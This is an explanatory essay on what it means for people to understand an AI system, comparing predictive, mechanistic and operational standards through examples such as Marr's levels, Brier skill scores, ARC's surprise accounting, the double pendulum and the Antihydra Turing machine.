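# What counts as understanding an AI system: prediction, mechanism and control

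## What it means to say that people do or do not understand AI

Modern AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on artificial neural networks, which are programs that use billions of numbers to turn an input into an output. A computer sets these numbers automatically in a process called training. Companies build, sell and keep improving these systems, yet informed people disagree about whether anyone understands them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that experts do know the mechanism of such networks, "because we designed and built them".

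Both sides have roughly the same facts but differ over what a person must know, or be able to do, for the word "understand" to apply. Guest and colleagues themselves complain that "understand" is not a technical term in these discussions.

### How people make a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Engineers design its architecture and training procedure.

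A model's architecture is its fixed pattern of calculation. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer architecture, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes step by step. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one an identifying number. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The program then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, the vectors take up information from the text before them. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the program converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

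All of this involves multiplying by a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. Nobody knows in advance which values would work, so they have to be found through training. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers start with random weights and have the model predict the next word of a snippet of text. A separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. Further training on examples of instructions and good replies, and on people's ratings of the model's answers, turns the text predictor into an assistant.

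Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. For each input, the model computes a new set of numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. Anyone with a copy of the model can read out all the weights and activations, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain.

Nobody can read out the steps by which the finished model answers, because nobody wrote them. Amodei contrasts this with ordinary software. In his example, a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but no programmer wrote the function by which a model summarises a financial document. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while what the network learns takes millions of weights to store. The paper finds such networks dramatically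 easier to understand through the code that makes them than through their weights.

Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people normally reverse engineer a device because somebody else built it and has not shared the plans. AI developers, however, reverse engineer their own product. In a popular metaphor, companies grow AI models rather than make them. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, has mixed feelings about this metaphor because it conveys that something is unknown but not what.

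### Which part is unknown

The neuroscientist David Marr provided a more exact vocabulary for this. In a book published in 1982, he argued that a full account of any information-processing system describes it at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the problem and what procedure it uses to solve it. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

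In a 2026 post on this dispute, the blogger kripken uses a hand-written chess program to show how the levels differ. At the top level, the program's purpose is to pick good moves and win. At the bottom, it is code in a language such as C++ running on a processor. Two programs can have the same purpose and run on the same kind of code but work quite differently in between. One may look positions up in a memorised list, while another may calculate ahead, following only promising lines and scoring the resulting boards by some rule, such as three points for a knight and five for a rook.

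The middle level also has practical value. Knowing that the program plays chess or runs on a certain chip is little help to someone who wants to beat it. But if it only ever looks three moves ahead, an opponent can prepare a threat that takes four, and if it relies only on memorised positions, a few odd moves will lead to a position it hasn't memorised. Somebody already knows these things about a hand-written program. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have explained what every number in it meant, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

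A network trained on chess games has the same purpose as the hand-written program, and its weights and hardware are open to inspection. But the people who trained it supplied examples of positions and good moves. They did not specify whether the network should memorise or calculate, or how far ahead it should look. The same is true of language models. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) observe that people understand the training objective well because they define it explicitly, but have to infer the algorithms and representations after training has produced them.

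People can predict some of a model's behavior from its training objective alone. A model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where that ought to make no difference. Ku and colleagues report a test of this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. However, Keller and Eisenmann stress that models keep showing abilities that researchers failed to predict even from the objective, the data and the architecture together.

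A network's algorithm is known in the sense that its architecture specifies the sequence of matrix multiplications. Anyone with enough time could do the arithmetic by hand and get the model's exact output. But this doesn't explain why one network plays chess brilliantly and another with the same architecture plays badly, since both perform the same kind of arithmetic. The explanation must lie in what each network's particular weights accomplish. Yudkowsky and Soares compare describing only the arithmetic to explaining a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels turn at different speeds, by talking about quantum fields. The account would be true, but the listener still wouldn't know what the gears do.

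For a few small tasks, researchers have found the algorithm a model uses, which is an explanation at Marr's middle level. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a language model trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The researchers found a handful of connections that record which kind of mark opened the text and copy that kind to the end. This circuit still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit. However, the model was much smaller than commercial ones, and large parts of its computation remained unexplained. Gyges doubts that such explanations always exist, because if a network's solution is complicated enough, no description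 of it may be shorter than the network itself.

### Who understands, and what

Whether people understand AI is a different question from whether AI understands anything, but the two are easily confused because they share a word and the same writers often discuss both. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), recommend writing such questions in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is whoever does the understanding and T is the thing understood. A chatbot is S when people ask whether it understands English, but in this report it is T, and S is a person or a group of people.

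Whether people understand a system is a separate question from whether the system understands anything. An engineer can understand every transistor in a pocket calculator without thinking that the calculator understands arithmetic, and a student can be sure that her teacher understands chemistry while knowing nothing about how the teacher's brain does it. For the same reason, ignorance about how a network works is not evidence that it has a mind. Some people argue that it is, and kripken sensibly accepts their premise that much remains unknown but rejects the inference.

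The choice of S matters too. Trott does not know exactly how a toaster oven works but assumes that someone does. Much of what outsiders do not know about commercial AI is like this. Companies keep the weights and training data of many leading models to themselves, but their employees have them, even if no single employee knows everything about a model. A field can therefore understand something that none of its members understands alone. But at the middle level of a large language model, most of the steps would remain unexplained even if all the employees pooled what they know, so "nobody understands it" is a claim about the whole field.

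Understanding also comes in degrees. Chen and colleagues note that philosophers commonly start from the idea that understanding means seeing how things are connected, and a person can see more or fewer of the connections. An opponent who learns how deep a chess program searches understands it better than before, and better still after learning how it values a rook. A person may also know the inside of a device thoroughly but have little idea how it will interact with its surroundings, or the reverse. A yes or no answer to "do experts understand AI?" therefore leaves out how much they understand, which aspects, and by what standard.

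### Three standards and four tests

Three standards cover most of what people have in mind.

- **Predictive standard:** you understand a system if you can say in advance what it will do, at a stated level of description and over a stated range of conditions.
- **Mechanistic standard:** you understand a system if you can say which parts and steps produce its behaviour, in terms a person can follow.
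- **Operational standard:** you understand a system if you can build, steer, diagnose and repair it reliably.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how the standards of prediction and mechanism can give different results. One program predicts how far an object falls in a given time by looking up the distance in a table of past observations, and it answers 83% of the questions on a test correctly. Another uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time, and it answers only 76% correctly because the formula ignores air resistance. Chen and colleagues ask which program understands falling objects, and the same question can be asked about two people, one with the table and one with the equation. The person with the table predicts better on that test, but the person with the equation can say what the distance depends on and how. The equation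 also gives answers for times nobody has recorded, so it might predict better on a wider test. Anyone using the predictive standard therefore has to state the range of conditions it covers.

Jordi Bieger and Kristinn Thórisson had already drawn similar distinctions in *Evaluating Understanding* (2017), which proposed four kinds of test for whether an AI system understands its task: prediction, achieving goals, explanation, and creation or re-creation. The tests don't depend on the candidate being a machine, so they can equally well test the understanding of people who study machines.

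The running example is an adder, an electronic circuit that takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs their sum as two binary digits, with time delays at several points. To test prediction, the examiner gives the values at some points in the circuit and asks for the values at others. The candidate may also have to infer which inputs could have caused a given output. To test goal achievement, the examiner might ask the candidate to bring one output to 1 before a deadline while controlling only two of the three inputs and keeping a certain point inside the circuit at 0. To test explanation, the examiner might ask why a gate that needs both its inputs on has just switched on. If the first input was on all along and the second has just come on, a good answer picks out the second. To test re-creation, the examiner might ask the candidate to build an OR gate, which switches on when at least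 one input is on, from one AND gate and three NOT gates.

Bieger and Thórisson consider testing prediction alone the least thorough way to examine understanding, and think each additional kind of test improves the examination. They argue that a candidate without understanding might pass some of the tests but would be unlikely to pass all four.

Prediction belongs to the predictive standard, goal achievement to the operational one, and explanation to the mechanistic one. Bieger and Thórisson would reject a list of pixel values as an explanation of why a picture shows a dog, and would want to hear about fur, ears and a leash instead. A complete printout of a language model's weights and activations fails as an explanation for the same reason.

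Re-creation is harder to classify. The exercise with the OR gate is a building task, which suggests the operational standard. But Bieger and Thórisson say that they do not mean physical re-creation, since nobody could then understand any part of the solar system. They mean producing a model of the phenomenon that leaves no aspect of it unexplained, which is a mechanistic standard. The two readings hardly differ for logic gates, because a person who assembles an OR gate on purpose knows what each part contributes. They differ more for neural networks, because a company can run its training code a second time and obtain another model about as good as the first without learning any more about the steps inside either. Bieger and Thórisson quote the physicist Richard Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand", which makes the ability to create a thing necessary for understanding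 it, but language models show that this ability is not sufficient.

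## The predictive standard: knowing a system well enough not to be surprised by it

Under the predictive standard, a person understands a system if she can say in advance what it will do. Nobody can check such a claim until she makes it more specific. Suppose she says she can predict how a certain language model multiplies whole numbers. Her claim could be trivial or astonishing, depending on six details.

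| Detail of the claim | A version that is easy to meet | A version that is hard to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Whether the model will answer at all | Which wrong answer it will give when it fails |
| Level of description | "It fails more often on longer numbers" | The exact wording of every reply |
| Range of conditions | Two-digit numbers, plainly typed | Any numbers in any wording, including from users who try to mislead the model |
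| Accuracy | Right about 6 replies in 10 | Right about 999 replies in 1,000 |
| Baseline | Do better than a coin toss | Do better than someone who knows the model's success rate for each length of number |
| Running the model | She may first run it on the same question | She may only reason about it |

A coarser level of description usually makes prediction easier, but not always. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a scale that starts with one user's query to one system and ends with the direction of the whole field of AI over several years, which is not easy to predict. The paper also points out that people often don't need to anticipate everything a system does, since original output is part of its promise. Someone who could write out a chatbot's reply word for word beforehand would have little reason to ask for it. The standard is therefore worth arguing about only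 for high-level behaviour, meaning the tasks a system can do, the errors it makes and the aims it seems to pursue.

The range of conditions matters most to people who want to rely on a prediction. Someone who has watched a model answer ten thousand plainly typed arithmetic problems may predict its next answer very well and still not know how it will respond when a user insists that 7 × 8 is 54.

The predictive standard becomes empty if forecasters may run the model on the case they are predicting. Anyone with a copy of the weights can get the model's exact reply this way, as long as the program doesn't choose tokens at random. Everyone who had downloaded a model would then count as understanding it perfectly, even if they knew nothing about how it works. But banning all runs would be too strict, because watching a system work is an ordinary way to learn about it. A sensible rule lets forecasters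 study as many other runs as they like, but requires them to commit to a prediction before anyone runs the case in question.

### Seeing the outcome without doing the calculation

Physicists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In a lecture passage that the blog *physics by seat of pants* (2009) reproduces, Richard Feynman argues that someone can understand the mathematics of Maxwell's equations completely and still not understand the physics, even though physicists accept that the equations contain all of electrodynamics. He cites Paul Dirac, who held that he understood an equation if he could figure out the character of its solution "without actually solving it".

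The dispute about AI includes an argument similar to the one Feynman rejects. Everything a language model does is arithmetic, and experts know that arithmetic completely. By Dirac's test, this means they only have the equations. They would understand the model if they could also tell from its weights, or from how it came about, what sort of thing it will do.

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, applied this test to brains and to artificial networks. They cite fluid mechanics as a success, because an expert can say a good deal about a particular flow without solving the governing equations numerically each time. If simulating every detail of a neural circuit were the only way to predict behaviour, they would be "loath to say" that they understood how the behaviour arises. Researchers can inspect everything in an artificial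 network and run virtually any experiment on it, yet Gao and Ganguli found that the field still lacked a meaningful understanding of such networks.

Theorists could say a few things about deep networks without simulating them. One concerned how the complexity of the functions a network can compute grows with its number of layers. Another was that saddle points, where the error is level but can still fall in some direction, slow learning more than local minima, where it can't. These results describe networks in general, so a person could know all of them and still be unable to say whether a particular trained network can multiply.

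The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks defined the idea in 2005. Chirimuuta (2020) recounts in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* that they imagined an oracle, a black box that predicts every observation perfectly. They denied that it would count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how the predictions come about. On their account, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if those scientists can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without "performing exact calculations". Chirimuuta's example is a simple model of a neuron in the visual system. Anyone who knows the model expects, without putting in any numbers, that more light in the neuron's excitatory field will produce a stronger response.

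The letter-counting test on GPT-4 is another example. It comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), in which McCoy, Yao, Friedman and colleagues derived their prediction from the training objective without tracing any activations. Within that narrow range of behavior, GPT-4 was intelligible in de Regt and Dieks's sense.

Because the definition refers to context, a theory may be intelligible to one group and opaque to another, depending on what their training lets them see at a glance. The definition can also count a theory as understood when experts in it say it isn't. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* points out that physicists can already recognise the characteristic consequences of quantum theory without exact calculation, so by this criterion they already seem to understand it. Yet Feynman thought he could safely say that nobody really understands quantum mechanics.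 People can disagree about whether physicists understand quantum mechanics while agreeing about every experiment, and the same may sometimes be true of the dispute about whether anyone understands AI systems.

A review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more serious worry. De Regt requires a scientific explanation to rest on an intelligible theory, fit the observations and be consistent. The reviewer objects that a just-so story, made up after the fact to suit what happened, might meet all these conditions. It is hard to see why such a story should give anyone understanding.

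### Beliefs that rule something out

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007) argues that a belief should constrain what its holder expects to experience, a test that many just-so stories fail. Someone who believes that a building is about 120 metres tall, and that gravity accelerates a falling object by 9.8 metres per second every second, should expect to hear a bowling ball crash about five seconds after she drops it from the roof, even though neither belief is about sound. If she hears it after two seconds, something she believed was false.

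The theory of phlogiston, the substance that alchemists thought caused fire, fails the predictive standard. In Yudkowsky's account, the alchemists used it only to explain fires they had already seen, never to make predictions. He therefore recommends asking of any belief which experience must *not* happen if it is true, because a belief compatible with every outcome can't be used to predict anything.

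Surprise depends on what the observer expected, so the same reply from the same chatbot may astonish one person and bore another. Frequent surprise is therefore a sign that someone's picture of the system needs work. But Yudkowsky warns in *Beware the Unsurprised* that a lack of surprise may not mean the picture is good. The picture may be too vague for anything to contradict it, or the person may not have taken in what the event implies, or may only want to look poised.

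In information theory, the surprise of an event, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that an observer gave it beforehand. This measure separates vague observers from well-informed ones. An observer who thinks a system might do any of 1,024 things, all equally likely, has 10 bits of surprise whatever happens, even if he doesn't feel surprised. Someone who gave the same outcome a probability of one half has only 1 bit.

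### Two ways of being unimpressed

A strong form of the predictive standard requires a person to have a model of the system good enough that its high-level behaviour leaves her unimpressed. Whether the system writes a sonnet or botches a sum, she expected it. The philosopher Carl Hempel, whom Chirimuuta quotes, similarly connected understanding with expectation. He wrote in 1965 that an explanation shows an event "was to be expected", given the circumstances and the laws of nature, and that it enables people to understand the event in this sense.

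Good and bad neural networks do the same kind of arithmetic, so knowing what that arithmetic is does not help anyone predict whether a language model will produce a sonnet or gibberish. Yet people are also unimpressed with AI because they know what it is made of, and they usually say "It is only matrix multiplication." By Yudkowsky's test, this remark rules out nothing about what language models can do, so it is no reason to be unimpressed when one writes a sonnet.

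Some remarks that sound just as dismissive do have content. *Against LLM Reductionism* examines descriptions of language models as pattern matchers or huge look-up tables, and argues that people who use them generally mean something about ability. If a model has only learned shallow patterns, it should do badly on data unlike its training data. The essay considers these descriptions poor, but anyone can test that prediction by giving a model new kinds of problems.

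In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum introduced ELIZA, a program he had written to hold typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. He wrote that such programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but that once someone explains the workings in plain enough language, the "magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks he could have written the program himself.

Weizenbaum was right that ELIZA stops impressing people once they learn how it works, because they can then predict its replies. ELIZA found key words and rearranged the user's sentence. One of its rules took any sentence containing "you", then some other words, then "me", and replied "What makes you think I", followed by those other words and "you". A reader who learns this rule can work out that "It seems that you hate me" will produce "What makes you think I hate you". Explaining matrix multiplication may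 take away a language model's magic in the same way, but the listener hasn't come to understand the model, because he can predict no more of its replies than before.

Since the feeling is the same, asking people how impressed they are will not show which of them could have predicted the behaviour. Asking them afterwards what they had expected is hardly better, because people tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it, which is called hindsight bias. In a study published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the likelihood of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow before the visits took place. Afterwards, they asked the same students to recall their estimates. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened. A person who sincerely reports that a new AI system did nothing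 unexpected could be making the same mistake.

Forecasts recorded before the event remove this problem, but they have to cover failures as well as successes. Someone who expects that every new system can do everything will never be surprised by a success, and will be wrong about every failure.

### Scoring forecasts against a baseline

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes a definition of understanding that applies to both people and machines and treats understanding as a matter of degree. The definition relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which Freeborn defines by two conditions. The data must have a description shorter than a full list of them, and that description must support predictions whose reliability "materially exceeds chance". Each condition has a corresponding measure, and the Brier score is a common choice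 for predictions.

For a system that either succeeds or fails at each task, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability of success and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), averaged over all the tasks. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose the system succeeds at 70% of the tasks. A forecaster who knows this figure and nothing else will say 70% every time. She is off by 0.3 on the successes and by 0.7 on the failures, so her score is

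0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

The baseline is to forecast the system's overall success rate, 70%, for every task, which scores 0.21. A forecaster's skill is 1 minus the ratio of his score to the baseline's. If he scores 0.105, his skill is 1 − 0.105/0.21 = 0.5, so he has removed half of the baseline's error. He could do this by knowing for certain how half the tasks will turn out and saying 70% for the rest, provided that the system does succeed at 70% of the rest. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so his skill is about −0.19, which is worse than the baseline.

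High raw accuracy can hide a predictor's complete lack of skill. If a system succeeds at 99% of its tasks, someone who always predicts success will be right 99% of the time without knowing which tasks are hard for it. The tasks it fails are usually the ones people most want to know about.

The choice of baseline can also change the skill score. Suppose that half of the tasks in the first example are of an easy type, at which the system succeeds 95% of the time, and the other half are of a harder type, at which it succeeds 45% of the time. Its overall success rate is still 70%. Someone who knows these two rates and can tell the types apart scores 0.1475. Against that baseline, the forecaster who scored 0.105 has a skill of only about 0.29. Much of what looked like insight into the system was knowledge that some tasks are harder than others. No single baseline is correct, so anyone reporting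 skill has to name the one they used.

### Scoring explanations in bits

Many explanations of neural networks come after researchers have seen the behaviour, when it is too late for a forecast. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a way to score these as well. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula:

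Total surprise = surprise of explanation + surprise given explanation.

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, including every choice that had to be right for no apparent reason. The second is how surprising the behaviour remains to someone who has the explanation.

A program with ten yes-or-no inputs can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different combinations of them. If it answers "yes" to every combination, someone without an explanation finds each answer as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, so the answers carry 1,024 bits of surprise in total. If she finds a 40-bit rule from which every answer follows, the total, counting the rule itself, falls to 40 bits. If a 40-bit rule only makes each "yes" 90% likely, about 156 bits of surprise remain, for a total of 196. A table of all the answers also removes the surprise, but it takes 1,024 bits to state, so the total is no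 lower than without an explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. The explanation improves in stages.

| What the explanation includes | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
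| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate is on whenever at least one of its two inputs is on, which for random inputs happens three times in four. Noticing that the circuit ends in an OR gate therefore makes TRUE a much less surprising output. Two halves of the circuit feed this gate, and the pattern of their NOT gates makes them tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. Stating this pattern takes 15 bits, and it reduces the surprise of the output by barely more than that. There is also a second pattern: wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two is always true and the final OR gate is always on.

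The first term of the formula guards against adjusting explanations after the fact, as an advance record does for forecasts. An alchemist who adds a new property to phlogiston after every fire may end up with a theory that fits all the fires, but each new property adds bits to that term. The formula can also show when to stop looking for a better explanation. If a network has simply memorised a set of facts, there may be no explanation of its answers with a lower total than a table of the facts, and ARC then accepts the table as good enough. Gyges suspects that some networks have no description shorter than themselves. If that is correct, it limits what anyone could gain by this measure.

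Counting the bits is less objective than the example suggests. What counts as one choice is fairly clear in the circuit, but for a large network, two careful people might describe the same explanation in different vocabularies and count different numbers of bits. One of the researchers concedes in a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that much of the accounting remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

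ARC has tried heuristic explanations on a very small transformer trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Other researchers, including Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and Lawrence Chan, had already written proofs that this network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Their longest proof amounts to running the network on every possible input, while their shortest establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs of intermediate length use some knowledge of the network's structure to get a better guarantee for a given length. However, a proof has to allow for the worst case of every interaction inside the network, which ARC considers hopeless for large networks. A heuristic explanation instead assumes that parts do not interact in any special way until somebody points out that they do. Mathematicians reason like this when they guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. On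 the small transformer, the heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven minimums did.

ARC has since set a target that depends on the rule about running the system. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, ARC wants to predict properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network, with a guarantee of doing at least as well as sampling. Sampling means running the network on many inputs and counting what happens. It works well for common behaviour, but a million runs will probably miss something the network does once in a billion, which an explanation could in principle reveal.

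So far this has proved hard even for tiny networks. ARC later released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. At the time of release, the largest network its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had also put substantial effort into one with 432 weights without fully understanding it.

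## Mechanism without prediction, and prediction without mechanism

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. On their account, a scientist explains an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. Suppose a full, sealed glass bottle of water cracks in a garden overnight. Water expands when it freezes, glass barely stretches, and the temperature fell to −10 °C, so the bottle had to crack. Anyone who had this information the evening before could have predicted the crack by the same deduction. Hempel and Oppenheim held that the only difference is whether the deduction comes before or after the event, and that an explanation is incomplete if it could not have been used to predict the event.

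Hempel and Oppenheim's thesis combines two claims. The first is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, which implies that nobody understands why something happened unless they could have predicted it. The second is that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, so predicting well is enough for understanding. In 1965 Hempel still defended the first claim but left the second open.

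### Explanations that would have made poor forecasts

In *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959), Michael Scriven argued against the thesis that anything that explains an event could also have predicted it. If a valley floods and only the animals that can swim survive, a biologist can explain afterwards why they survived. She could not have predicted their survival without predicting the flood, which evolutionary theory does not cover. At most, she could have predicted that the swimmers would do better if the valley flooded.

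Scriven's other well-known case is paresis, a disorder of the brain that causes dementia and paralysis. Only people with syphilis develop it, so a patient's syphilis explains his paresis. But few people with syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor who knew about the infection should have predicted that this patient would not develop it.

Invented figures can illustrate how much the infection explains. If 1 person in 100 has untreated syphilis, and 5 in 100 of those develop paresis, then 1 person in 2,000 develops it. For someone who knows only this overall rate, a case of paresis carries about 11 bits of surprise. Knowing that the patient has untreated syphilis raises the probability to 1 in 20 and cuts the surprise to about 4.3 bits, but paresis is still the less likely outcome.

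Hempel replied that syphilis does not adequately explain paresis, because paresis so rarely follows it. He pointed out that only people who buy a ticket can win a sweepstake, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why somebody won. He was right that syphilis can't explain why one patient developed paresis when most infected people did not. But it does explain why that patient developed it and his uninfected brother did not, and doctors who know this can prevent future cases by treating the infection. So a person can understand a good deal about an event that she would have correctly judged unlikely.

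The barometer is the usual counterexample to the claim that prediction is enough for understanding. A sharp fall in its reading often comes before a storm, so a sailor can forecast storms fairly well by watching the needle. But the needle doesn't explain the storm. Falling air pressure moves the needle and is also part of the weather system that brings the storm. A sailor could not cause or prevent a storm by tampering with the needle.

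### A system that magnifies small errors

A double pendulum is a rod that swings from a fixed joint, with a second rod hanging from its lower end. A physicist can write its equations of motion on half a page, and four numbers, the angle and turning speed of each rod, describe its state completely. It has no hidden parts, and nothing in its equations is random. By the mechanistic standard, people understand it about as well as they understand anything. Yet if someone releases it from high up, nobody can predict which way it will be swinging half a minute later.

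The difficulty is that any error in measuring the start keeps multiplying. While the error is small, it grows on average according to

δ(*t*) = δ₀ × e^(λ*t*),

where δ₀ is the error at the start, *t* is the time, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the rate of growth. The rate depends on the rods and on how hard they are swinging. If the error grows tenfold every second, which corresponds to a λ of about 2.3 per second, two forecasters with different instruments do as follows.

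| Seconds after release | Error with a good instrument | Error with one 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001° | 0.000001° |
| 2 | 0.1° | 0.0001° |
| 4 | 10° | 0.01° |
| 7 | Forecast useless | 10° |

The better instrument extends the forecast by three seconds. The motion is chaotic, meaning that it is extremely sensitive to the starting angle. Forecasting a full minute of it to within 10° would require knowing that angle to within 10⁻⁵⁹ degrees. At the end of a rod one metre long, that is a distance about 10⁴⁶ times smaller than a proton.

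### A machine whose fate nobody can prove

Some systems are hard to predict even when people know their starting state exactly, so measurement error can't be the only obstacle. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a head that moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step the head reads a cell, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right and enters a new internal state. The table below lists every rule of a six-state machine called Antihydra, taken from *BB(6)*, the working record of the online research collaboration bbchallenge.

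| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, go right, enter B | Write 1, go right, enter A |
| B | Write 0, go left, enter C | Write 1, go left, enter E |
| C | Write 1, go left, enter D | Write 1, go left, enter C |
| D | Write 1, go left, enter A | Write 0, go left, enter B |
| E | Write 1, go left, enter F | Write 1, go right, enter E |
| F | Halt | Write 0, go right, enter A |

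The machine starts in state A on a tape full of zeros. Nobody knows whether it ever halts.

The question comes from the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find the largest number of steps a machine with a given number of states can take before halting. For five states, bbchallenge gives the answer as 47,176,870. Brubaker's *Why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* describes the method for six states as discarding every machine that runs for ever and timing the rest, but researchers can't always tell which machines run for ever. Antihydra was one of 1,303 six-state machines still undecided at the end of October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines count once.

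Researchers know what Antihydra is doing. After a short opening, its steps amount to a procedure that bbchallenge gives in a few lines of code. The procedure starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. At each step, it adds 2 to the counter if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, then increases the number by half of itself, rounding the half down. The machine halts if the counter ever reaches −1, which can happen only if the odd numbers at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. The first ten numbers are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and 303. Seven of these are even and three are odd, so the counter then stands at 11.

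A schoolchild could follow this explanation, which is at Marr's middle level, but it doesn't let anyone prove whether the machine halts.

Knowing a system's rules may not let us predict its behaviour in advance. One reason is what Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). A process is irreducible in this sense if no method can reach its outcome with much less work than following it step by step. A falling ball is reducible because we can use the formula *d* = ½*gt*² to find its position after three seconds without first working out its position at two. One of Wolfram's main examples of irreducibility is Rule 30, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from a single black cell, it produces a pattern so irregular that Wolfram believes nobody can jump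 ahead to a distant row.

Chaos and irreducibility limit prediction in different ways. We can compute a double pendulum's motion far ahead, but the answer will be wrong because small errors in the starting measurements grow. For an irreducible process, we may have exactly the right starting numbers and still be unable to finish the calculation before the process itself finishes. It can be even harder to predict whether a machine halts. If it does halt, running it will eventually show that, but no finite run can show that it will run forever.

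A process may also be partly reducible. Hydra, a sister machine to Antihydra, follows a nearly identical procedure. In the opening stretch that bbchallenge reports, six rounds of arithmetic replace 7,713 of its steps. The Russian technology site iXBT reported a larger effort of this kind in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built a system around Google's Gemini model. It found compact rules for 11 six-state machines that nobody had documented before, and proved the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The rules describe how the machines work and cover many steps at once, but nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 halts.

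### Predicting at a higher level

Predictivists think that understanding a system consists in being able to predict it. They can accept all of these facts and reply that people who understand such systems do predict them, but at a coarser level.

The reply works well for the double pendulum. In one with light rods of equal length and equal weights at their ends, neither rod will ever swing over the top if the two are held in a straight line, less than about 70° from hanging straight down, and then let go, because the pendulum doesn't have enough energy. After a very gentle release, it will move in a mixture of two regular oscillations. After a release from high up, its motion will usually be chaotic, and λ indicates how many seconds of useful forecast a given instrument will allow. Each of these predictions could turn out false, so they are not empty. A student who had memorised the equations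 but couldn't make any of these predictions would fail Dirac's test, and most physicists would say that she didn't understand the pendulum.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so detailed weather forecasts lose most of their value after roughly two weeks. Climate scientists can still forecast that Paris will be warmer next July than next January and that adding carbon dioxide to the air will warm the planet. Average temperatures depend mainly on how much energy the Earth receives and loses, and very little on where a particular storm begins.

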